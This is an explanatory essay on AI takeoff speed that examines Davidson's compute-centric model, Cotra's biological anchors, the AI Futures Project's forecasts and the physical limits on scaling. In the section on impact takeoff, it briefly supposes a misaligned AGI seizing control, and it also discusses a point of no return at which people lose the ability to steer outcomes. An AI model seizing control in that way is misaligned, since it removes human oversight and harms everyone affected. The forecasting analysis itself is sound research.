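# Will scaling current AI methods reach AGI, and what does the doubt do to takeoff speed?

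## What takeoff speed measures, and what the usual forecasts assume

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it. How long it will last is a separate forecasting question from when human-level AI will arrive. A takeoff of twenty years would give governments and safety researchers time to learn from small failures in early systems. A takeoff of a few months would give them almost no time, and would raise the odds of one developer getting far ahead before anyone could catch up.

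Much of the numerical work on the question builds on two reports, one by Ajeya Cotra from 2020 and Tom Davidson's extension of it, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023. Both reports assume that enough computing power, used with improved versions of today's methods, will produce human-level AI, which many researchers doubt. If the doubters are right, takeoff could be slower, or progress could stall for years and then happen all at once, on hardware that accumulated during the stall. Which of these to expect depends partly on how one defines "takeoff" and "today's methods".

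### AGI and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether it is a single system or a collection of specialised ones. Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the worker's brain. The cognitive part of a plumber's job is therefore looking at the leak, listening to it and deciding what to do next.

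Other definitions are in use, and forecasts depend heavily on which one is chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The time needed to put machines to work presumably explains some of that 69-year gap, but it can hardly explain all of it, since different wordings of the same milestone also shift the answers by ten or fifteen years.

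Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so both better algorithms and more hardware increase it. If one operation with 2025 software achieves as much as ten did with 2020 software, as Davidson supposes for illustration, then a 2025 training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms.

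### The clock from 20% to 100%

Unless otherwise noted, takeoff speed below means Davidson's measure, the number of years from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily automate all of them. Takeoffs of under 1 year or over 10 years are the tails, the unlikely extremes of the forecast.

The percentages weight each task by its share of everything people earned in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could do the engineering and rearrange the work within one year if they made it a priority. A task that meets these conditions counts whether or not organisations actually automate it.

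"Automate" is a stricter word than "perform", because to automate a task, AI has to be able to replace all the people doing it. An AI that could perform half of all cognitive tasks would automate almost none of them if the world had only enough hardware to run a single copy. The measured length of takeoff therefore depends on the stock of chips as well as on how capable the best system is.

Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". AI could reach 5% through one isolated success, such as automated driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, the value at stake is about $10 trillion a year, roughly assuming that world output is $100 trillion and that half of it pays for labour. Starting at 5% instead would give a longer takeoff for the same events.

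No published statistic directly measures the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. In 2023 Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market, then between $10 billion and $100 billion, that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Davidson was guessing what AI could do from what customers had paid for, and the two can differ a lot. The list of tasks also becomes outdated as people start doing kinds of work that nobody did in 2020.

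The effective compute gap, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap, is how many times more effective compute AGI needs than 20% automation does. If compute is what separates the two milestones, takeoff time is roughly the gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it. Davidson uses this method to estimate a median takeoff time of about three years.

### What AI could do and what it changes

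Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and pass human ability, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to transforming it. The time from 20% to 100% measures capabilities takeoff. Davidson thinks impact takeoff probably matters more but is harder to forecast, because more things can obstruct it.

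A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Regulation and caution might keep very able systems out of the economy and ease only over decades. The impact could also be more sudden than the progress behind it, if regulation kept AI from having almost any economic effect until a misaligned AGI seized control. Historical examples are little help in judging which is more likely. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electricity in American factories trailed its adoption by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. They also point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

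Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the best-known impact measure in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling in 4 years before it first doubles in 1 year, and fast if the 1-year doubling comes first. The rationale is that a cruder version of a powerful AI should come earlier and already be very valuable, so growth should pass through an intermediate stage.

Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by recent standards. Doubling in 4 years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. An earlier Astral Codex Ten post on Davidson's work compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but too steep to ski down safely.

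Davidson restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and one of 2 or less slow. In the historical series he uses, every ratio since 1913 has been below 2, and the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of 2 to 3. A ratio above 4 is plausible around the agricultural revolution. A fast takeoff would be very unusual by that record, though the older figures are rough and the sample is only a handful of doublings.

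The two measures can give different takeoff speeds for the same events. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as bricks. AI could go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in a year while output took much longer to respond.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objects to output measures more generally. He argues that what people care about is the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to steer the outcome. The capabilities that cause it may not be the ones that speed up the economy, and it could come years before growth picks up. His historical example is European empire, which had taken much of the world by 1700, before world output visibly accelerated. He later conceded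 that the example was weaker than he had thought, because European growth was already fast by earlier standards. His general point still holds, and Davidson partly agrees with it, treating output as a lagging sign and putting the capability measures first.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff as the time from human-level AI, where Davidson's measure stops, to AI far beyond human level. AI Impacts, a research group, gives his categories as decades or centuries for slow, months or years for moderate, and minutes to days for fast. The two measures are easy to confuse. Even Sarma and colleagues, who warn at length about mismatched definitions, describe Davidson's measure as running from human-level to substantially superhuman systems, which is Bostrom's measure.

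### The compute-centric assumption

Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, and that software progress since then only lowers that amount. The premise is more modest than it sounds, because he gives the experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment with the enormous new supply of compute and design the training run. They would then reach AGI by improving and enlarging existing approaches, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms".

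Let C be physical compute and S the efficiency of software relative to 2020. Suppose developers can train AGI once S × C reaches a finite threshold E*. The strongest sceptics deny that E* is finite for present methods. On that view, efficiency gains can't be enough, because no finite multiplier can meet an infinite requirement, and AGI would need a change in what the system can learn.

The premise goes back to Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. Her target was transformative AI, which Cold Takes, the blog of Holden Karnofsky, glosses as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then asked when somebody could afford that much. The hypotheses to which she gave most weight start from the human brain and use this formula:

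training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is how much the model calculates per subjective second, meaning a second of its own experience. Cotra's central estimate was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and her central estimate was about 3 × 10^14. K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H, her largest uncertainty, is the length of one example in subjective seconds, which could be anywhere from one second to several years. Her median estimates run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on H.

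The assumption enters through P, K and α. Cotra based the ratio of computation to parameters on the networks of the time, and the amount of data needed on a scaling law, an empirical regularity in how such networks learn. If a transformative system needs some ability that those networks would never acquire, the formula still produces a number, but it has no bearing on when the system will arrive.

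She recognized the issue. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, she distinguishes steady algorithmic improvement from a breakthrough that takes a transformative model from "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Her forecast, though, measures everything in compute. A guide on the site of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains that she reserved 10% of her probability for the case in which all her anchors fall well short of the compute required. That reserve appears to cover a larger compute requirement, not the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough.

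Davidson kept Cotra's distribution over training requirements but added, among other changes, the effect of AI on the pace of AI research. His median date for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 in her forecast.

In a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year, against the 3.6 times that Cotra and Davidson expected, mostly because software efficiency tripled each year when they had assumed growth of about 30%. He concludes that their framework was sound but one input was badly wrong. That seems right for AI progress so far, which could be measured as a multiple of compute. It is weaker evidence about the progress that remains, because the earlier curve could look just as smooth even if the last few abilities need a different kind of method. Alexander also reports that no paradigm shift has occurred, but that depends on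 what counts as one. He treats the arrival around 2024 of test-time compute, meaning that a model calculates for longer before it answers, as only a kink in the trend.

### What "current methods" means

In the narrow sense, "current methods" means larger pretraining runs, in which bigger networks learn to predict more text and other data. A middle reading adds what developers now do with the pretrained network. They apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that succeeds at a task, and they let the model reason at length and use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The wide reading includes all deep learning, which means any way of training many-layered neural networks, including methods nobody has designed yet.

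People who seem to disagree about scaling are often reading "current methods" differently. Sarma and colleagues' categories of forecasters include "scaling maximalists", who expect current architectures with more compute and AI-assisted research to reach AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s, and "paradigm shift advocates", who think deep learning is sound but not enough by itself. The advocates range from people who want a better architecture to people who want a radical departure. On the wide reading, those who want only a better architecture believe current methods suffice.

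Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, holds that language models which produce text piece by piece cannot reach human-level intelligence. He proposes an alternative that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it, but this is also a neural network. He is therefore a sceptic on the narrow and middle readings and close to a believer on the wide one. Similarly, a critic who says that scaling has hit a wall may mean pretraining, while someone who replies that models keep improving may mean reinforcement learning, in which case their claims don't contradict each other.

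Below, "the current paradigm" has the middle reading, and a new paradigm is a method that would not come from improving and enlarging current systems. The border is blurred, and Davidson's premise is near it, because nobody knows what the experts of 2020 would have discovered in five years with vast amounts of compute. For takeoff, the label matters less than whether researchers have to find something whose discovery nobody can extrapolate from a trend. An architecture that took eight years to find would interrupt progress for eight years, even if everyone later called it deep learning.

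Such an interruption begins at a plateau, a level of automation beyond which further scaling of the current paradigm brings little. The research pause is the time from the plateau to a new paradigm that restarts progress. The term does not refer here to developers halting their training runs for safety. A compute overhang is computing capacity that already exists when the new paradigm arrives and that the new method could use at once.

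### Whether, when and how fast

Arguments about scaling often confuse three questions: whether AGI will come, when it will come, and how fast the last stretch will go. Doubt about scaling is mainly doubt that the current paradigm can reach AGI alone, and it need not imply a later date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and critic of Cotra's Bio Anchors report, expected a paradigm shift that her method could not represent, and concluded that AGI would come sooner than she forecast. As Astral Codex Ten retells the argument, if deep learning was going to produce AGI only in the 2050s, people working hard on alternatives would probably find one before then.

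The date AGI arrives does not determine takeoff speed. Davidson observes that, for a fixed compute requirement, a faster takeoff goes with a later AGI, because the weaker systems along the way did less to speed up research. If the requirement is uncertain, the relation reverses. AGI that is easier to build tends to arrive sooner and after a shorter takeoff, partly because a small total requirement leaves no room for a large effective compute gap. So if a forecaster comes to doubt scaling and moves AGI from 2035 to 2050, the effect on takeoff speed depends on how many of the fifteen extra years fall after AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks.

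## Calculating takeoff speed if scaling is enough

If some amount of effective compute is enough for AGI, takeoff time is roughly the effective compute gap divided by how fast the largest training run grows. Davidson's central guesses are a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or 10,000 times, and a speed of about 0.5 OOMs a year, which gives a takeoff of 8 years. This calculation leaves out any help that AI gives to AI research. When he includes that help in a simulation he calls the Full Takeoff Model, takeoff shrinks to about 3 years.

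### How wide the gap is

Nobody has measured the gap, and Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. The total compute required for AGI limits how large the gap can be. His median estimate of that requirement was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the largest training run by 2023 had used about 3 × 10^24, which left about 11.5 OOMs to go. (The figure in his summary is 7.5, apparently a slip.) He also thought that a run 300 times larger would still not produce AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, which puts the start of takeoff above 10^27 FLOP and the gap below 9 OOMs.

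Below that ceiling, the evidence on the size of the gap conflicts. GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses from the two models' abilities that two more such jumps might cross the gap. Together they would multiply compute by 90,000, or nearly 5 OOMs. Comparing brain sizes suggests a much smaller gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points if one extrapolates "heroically", in Davidson's word. That seems enough to go from doing a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to doing all of them. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, which would make the gap 2 OOMs.

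The brain comparison puts ability on a single scale, but AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. In a separate post on his findings, Davidson lists features that make a task suitable for AI, such as plentiful training data or answers that are easier to check than to produce. AI might therefore automate 20% of tasks while it is much less capable than people overall and still far from automating the rest. If the easy tasks need training examples that last ten seconds and the hard ones need examples that last a month, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.

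One argument for a small gap is that automating part of an office job often means reorganising the whole job. If that makes partial automation nearly as hard as full automation, AI will reach the 20% mark late, when it needs little further improvement to automate the rest. Four OOMs is a compromise between arguments whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and every result below is uncertain for that reason.

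### Three ways to grow a training run

The effective compute of the largest training run is its software efficiency times the FLOP per dollar times the dollars spent, so the growth rates of the three add. Davidson expects all three to grow faster after a "wake-up", when people realize how valuable AI is. In the model, this happens when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks.

He assumed that software efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years, deliberately slower than the one to two years that researchers had measured in particular fields. He then estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If cumulative spending grows by 25% a year after the wake-up, efficiency grows by 31% a year, or about 0.14 OOMs.

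Hardware research has had higher returns, with FLOP per dollar doubling about 5 times for each doubling of cumulative spending. Davidson expects annual spending to grow by 17% a year after the wake-up. Cumulative spending responds slowly, taking about eight years to start growing by more than 10% a year. FLOP per dollar therefore doubles only every three years or so at first, adding 0.1 OOMs a year, and its growth speeds up later.

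Spending on the largest run can grow in two ways. The world can buy more chips, and Davidson guesses that this spending will double every three years, given how long chip factories take to build. A developer can also take a larger share of the chips that already exist, which is much quicker but can't go on for long. Total speed is about 0.7 OOMs a year while that share is rising and falls to about 0.4 once it stops rising.

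In the central case, the rising share covers 1 of the gap's 4 OOMs, and the other 3 take most of the eight years. If the gap were 2 OOMs, the rising share would cover half of it, and crossing it would take two to three years. Halving the gap therefore cuts takeoff time by about two-thirds, and small gaps account for many of the model's shortest takeoffs.

### What automation adds

AI that can do some of the work of AI research will speed up the rest of the takeoff. Davidson estimates the speedup with a production function from the economics of automation. In this function, output depends on many tasks, and a parameter ρ (rho) describes how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. The more negative ρ is, the more a shortage on any one task limits total output.

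Suppose AI automates a share x of tasks. People move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work as before. If AI only keeps pace on its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor, which is the minimum effect. The maximum comes when AI work is so abundant that the automated tasks no longer limit output at all. Output is then

[(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

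times its old level. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating 50% by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64.

The same formula applies to research, with the year's research work in place of output. He expects the true effect on research to be near the top of the range, because training a model takes vastly more compute than running it. On his central assumptions, the hardware that exists when somebody first trains AGI could run about ten trillion copies of it.

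The full model adds limits to this formula because some tasks need machines. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment could speed up hardware research by at most about a hundredfold. Software research is similarly limited by the computing power available for experiments. The formula also gives only the immediate boost and leaves out the fact that faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

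Most of the acceleration comes late, so the first half of a takeoff could look like ordinary fast progress. In the median results of his simulation, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about every ten weeks when it is one year away.

### From eight years to three

With Davidson's best-guess inputs but no automation, the full model gives a takeoff of about 12 years. This is longer than the 8 years from the simple division because the full model includes more delays and bottlenecks. Automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster, shortening it to 5 years.

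The rest of the fall comes from uncertainty about the inputs. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing every input from a range between a cautious and an aggressive value, with half the draws on either side of his best guess. He threw out combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This ruled out pairing a low requirement for AGI with a large gap, so the median gap fell to 3.3 OOMs and the median takeoff to about 4 years. Takeoff shortened by another year when he allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. For example, when AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it might be able to do 40% of the tasks in AI research.

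He then repeated the runs with a median requirement near 10^31 FLOP, for people who think AGI is much easier to build. The table gives takeoff length in years for both sets of runs.

| Percentile | Median requirement near 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement near 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 |

All these figures come only from runs that reach full automation by 2100, which excludes between 10% and 20% of runs in the main set. AGI is presumably very hard to build in the excluded runs, and harder AGI goes with longer takeoffs, so the table probably understates the chance of a long takeoff.

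The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a different run of the simulation, with a median takeoff of 3.6 years. Changing how takeoff is measured makes a bigger difference. Davidson's median rises from 2.9 years to 4.3 when takeoff is measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research alone, because the count starts earlier. His own forecast keeps the median at 3 years but has wider tails than the simulation's, partly because the model cannot represent a sudden jump in capability.

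### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

In Davidson's analysis, the AGI requirement affects takeoff speed more than any other input, including the gap. One reason is that a lower requirement limits how large the gap can be. If 20% automation needs at least 10^27 FLOP, the gap can be up to 9 OOMs with an AGI requirement of 10^36, but only 4 with a requirement of 10^31. The other reason is that if the requirement is low, takeoff starts while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's computing power, so a developer can cross much of the gap just by using a bigger share.

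So a very long takeoff requires AGI to be very hard to develop. Davidson found it difficult to get a takeoff of more than 10 years from the model unless AGI would have required at least 10^38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

With the AGI requirement held fixed, the relation between dates and takeoff speed reverses. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP and the gap is 4 OOMs, 20% automation needs 10^32 FLOP. If the gap is 6 OOMs, 20% automation needs only 10^30, so useful AI arrives much earlier and has more time to attract investment and speed up research. Takeoff is slower, but AGI comes sooner. Davidson's rule of thumb is that making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. So someone who learns only that the intermediate systems are harder to build should expect later AGI and a faster takeoff.

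### Objections to the model

The rule about fixed difficulty holds only if one input of the model changes and the rest stay the same, but in the real world several causes of a slow takeoff may occur together. If takeoff is slow because certain tasks resist automation, people would still have to do those tasks in AI laboratories, so AI would speed up research less and ρ should be more negative. If ρ moves from −0.5 to −1.25, the maximum gain from 50% automation falls from 8 times to about 3.5 times. If the model also uses a gap of 7 OOMs and no longer allows longer thinking at run time to replace some training compute, AGI arrives later even though takeoff is slower.

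A related weakness is in the code, which derives the compute requirement for every level of automation from the AGI requirement and the gap. Suppose the last tasks are a thousand times harder than expected, so that AGI needs 10^39 FLOP, while 20% automation still needs 10^32. The code stretches the whole curve, which lowers the requirement for 5% automation from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. The wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, only because the last tasks got harder. If the curve is rewritten to keep the requirements for early tasks fixed, takeoff in this example lasts 11 years, compared with about 8.6 in the original.

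The original curve has some justification, because tasks that are close in difficulty above the 20% mark are probably close below it too. But forecasters who doubt scaling usually doubt that it will work for the last tasks in particular, and the code handles that case worst.

The claim that takeoff would last over 10 years only if AGI is very hard to develop has a similar limit. It came from varying the inputs of a model in which AI moves from one task to the next through more compute or software that uses compute better. If there is plenty of training data for the easy tasks but hardly any for the later ones, takeoff could be long even if AGI requires only modest compute. Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out data, and says this could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers can produce more.

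Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they get in each other's way. Davidson ranks the size of this penalty third among the inputs, and a harsher penalty than his default can delay full automation by around five years. Scott Alexander, who experimented with the model's settings for Astral Codex Ten, could remove the late explosion in progress by making extra researchers nearly useless, but he thought this required values that don't match what economists observe. He added that the usual values might not apply to a hundred million AI researchers, since that would be an unusual situation.

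Davidson lists several frictions, such as the time it takes to put AI to work and to move people to new work when AI takes over their tasks. To allow for these, he lengthens takeoff by about 30%, a figure he chose by judgment. He doesn't expect long delays inside AI research and chip production, where there is less regulation and there are no customers to win over.

AI's record in games is harder to dismiss. AI took decades to pass through the range of human skill in chess, Go and draughts, so it seems odd to expect it to pass through most of the economy's cognitive work in under ten years. Davidson replies that game programs had no surge of investment and no AI help with the research, and that the range from beginner to champion is much wider than the range among people who get paid to play. The last reply seems the best, because his measure covers tasks people already do for money. He still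 counts the record in games as a reason to consider a larger gap.

Alexander suspects more generally that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer agrees with prevailing opinion. He thought the AGI date of 2043 looked more vulnerable to this than the three-year takeoff, since there was no prevailing opinion about takeoff length.

### Which inputs are out of date

Software efficiency is the most clearly outdated input. Largely because of faster software progress, effective compute has grown by just over 1 OOM a year (the 10.7 times in Alexander's retrospective), twice the rate in Davidson's simple division. At that rate, a gap of 4 OOMs takes a little under four years to cross, not counting any further acceleration from automation. The rate may not last, because some of it came from growth in spending that can't continue for long.

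Davidson's date for the wake-up also looks too late. He guessed around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten was already calling "way too conservative" in 2023. Six per cent of cognitive tasks is worth about $3 trillion a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the revenue of the frontier AI companies at something like $20 billion in late 2025, growing about fourfold a year. Investors evidently paid for much larger training runs before AI was worth trillions.

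Early spending brings AGI closer but probably makes the very shortest takeoffs less likely. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the largest run could still increase its share of the world's chips by 3 to 4 OOMs, and that by 2030 only 1 to 2 would remain. Developers can't use any part of that increase to cross the gap if they have already used it before AI reaches the 20% mark.

The length of the tasks that AI can complete bears on the gap. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks how long tasks can get, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before models fail too often. The AI Futures Project estimates that this length has recently doubled about every four months, or grown eightfold a year. That is slightly slower than the tenfold annual growth in effective compute.

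This seems to support Davidson's fear that going from ten-second work to month-long work could take 5 OOMs or more, though the gap includes only the part of that progress left after 20% automation. If AI can already do software tasks that take people hours and is still short of 20%, then much of it came before the gap begins. This inference is loose because METR's trend is about coding, while Davidson's argument was about the length of training examples.

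The AI Futures Project says that the Full Takeoff Model, with compute and software progress brought up to date, gives a median for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It doesn't give a revised takeoff length. Faster software progress would shorten takeoff, probably by more than the smaller room for growth in spending would lengthen it.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has built a successor that drops the comparison with the brain. The group extrapolates METR's trend to estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding, then models what happens to AI research afterwards. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all the coders at a company trying to build AGI.

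Automated coding speeds up research only so far, because experiments still need computing power and a company has a limited amount. A company can learn more from the same computing power by choosing better experiments, so the model tracks "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. When AI matches the best human researcher at this, people are no longer needed in AI software research. Progress then depends on whether improvements in AI systems raise their research taste faster than new ideas get harder to find.

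In the median simulation, ideas get harder to find faster than AI's research taste improves. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take about 20% longer than the one before, and the intelligence explosion would fizzle out unless compute kept growing. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and takeoff can then take only months. In the project's earlier model, from *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, and only 17% of the new simulations speed up at least that quickly. The earlier model also left out diminishing returns to software research, and correcting this was one reason the project's date for automated coding became several years later.

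With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% for under three years. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These figures aren't comparable to Davidson's percentiles, because they cover a period that starts when one occupation is automated inside one company and ends well beyond AGI.

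The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update cited continued growth in METR's measure and the success of coding agents such as Claude Code, which was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

METR's measure is hard to extrapolate because nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. In a later update, the AI Futures Project added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. By these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19,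 which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months.

All three methods give similar dates, which the project finds somewhat encouraging. But it admits that its members may have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed, the same suspicion Alexander raised. The uplift figures also draw on surveys of employees at an AI company, who have reasons to overrate the help they get from AI.

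The same update added the training run to the takeoff simulation, because better training software has no effect until someone trains a model with it. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. All the project's forecasts now assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would add to the forecast times.

In both the new model and Davidson's, early AGI tends to go with a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo doubts that they are right about this. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 post, he argues that if AGI takes a long time, enormous amounts of compute will have accumulated by then, and the first methods to succeed will probably use it wastefully. Improving those methods could then make takeoff extremely fast.

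## Judging whether the inputs to scaling will run out

Davidson's takeoff times assume that developers can keep multiplying effective compute. Developers could run short of chips, electricity, data or money even while each larger model is still better than the last. Several forecasters expect at least one of these shortages to slow the growth of effective compute between 2027 and 2030. If they are right, takeoff could last much longer, though AGI would not necessarily need a new paradigm.

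### What ten times more compute buys

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's errors fall as its training run grows. The usual measure of error is loss, which is high when a language model gives a low probability to the text that comes next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.05. Ten times more compute therefore cuts loss by about 11%, and halving loss takes about a million (2^20) times more compute.

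Small falls in loss can bring large gains in ability. According to figures in Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, GPT-4's training run used about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2's. With Kaplan's exponent, that increase cuts loss by only 37%. Yet GPT-2 could produce only rudimentary text, while GPT-4 could solve quite sophisticated problems. Scale explains only part of this gain, since Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to it.

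One reason for the mismatch is that loss is an average over all the text. Most words are easy to predict, so a model can get much better at predicting the few that determine whether a proof is correct while the average changes little. Another is that the chance of making a mistake grows with the length of the task. If a single mistake makes the whole task fail, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of completing 138.

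Neither reason guarantees that the next tenfold increase will be worth its price. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, leaves open whether ability will grow in proportion to effective compute or only by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase. It adds that simple scaling laws sometimes break down. In the second case, steady progress requires developers to keep multiplying compute, so how long they can do so matters a great deal.

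### How much of the growth depends on spending

Genewein and colleagues give newer yearly rates for the three sources of growth in Davidson's calculation. Each year, compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, investment by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year.

Investment is the factor most exposed to limits. If it stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, or about 0.65 OOMs, which is faster than the 0.5 OOMs a year in Davidson's simple division.

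However, researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) makes this point and predicts that slower hardware growth will make new algorithms harder to find. If the yearly gain from algorithms halved in OOMs, from 3 times to about 1.7 times, the total gain would be only about 0.4 OOMs a year with investment flat. The severity of any slowdown depends largely on how much algorithmic progress relies on growing compute, which nobody has measured.

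### Electricity

The 2024 study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 400 times the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists. The study gives a range for what each physical limit would allow.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
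| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the delay as data passes through the chips. Larger models need more sequential steps, so beyond some size a training run can't finish in time, no matter how many chips it uses.

Whether scaling hits these limits before AGI depends on how much compute AGI needs. If software efficiency keeps tripling every year, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 will be equivalent to about 10^34 FLOP with 2020 software. That is 1,000 times Davidson's lower figure for the AGI requirement, 10^31, but 100 times less than his main figure of 10^36.

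Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first constraint on scaling. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 drew 27 megawatts, and a 2030 run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI also expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. A later study by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, estimated 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts.

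A developer could spread one training run over several sites, and Epoch AI's central guess was that the best-supplied American company could get about 8 gigawatts that way by 2030. For more power than that, companies would need new gas or solar plants, which would take three to five years to arrange. A shortage of electricity therefore seems more likely to delay larger runs than to prevent them.

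Developers have little room left to increase training compute by making runs longer. Training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year and have contributed a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, partly because better algorithms appear during the run. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). After that, they will need more chips, and more power at any one time, to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

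### Chips

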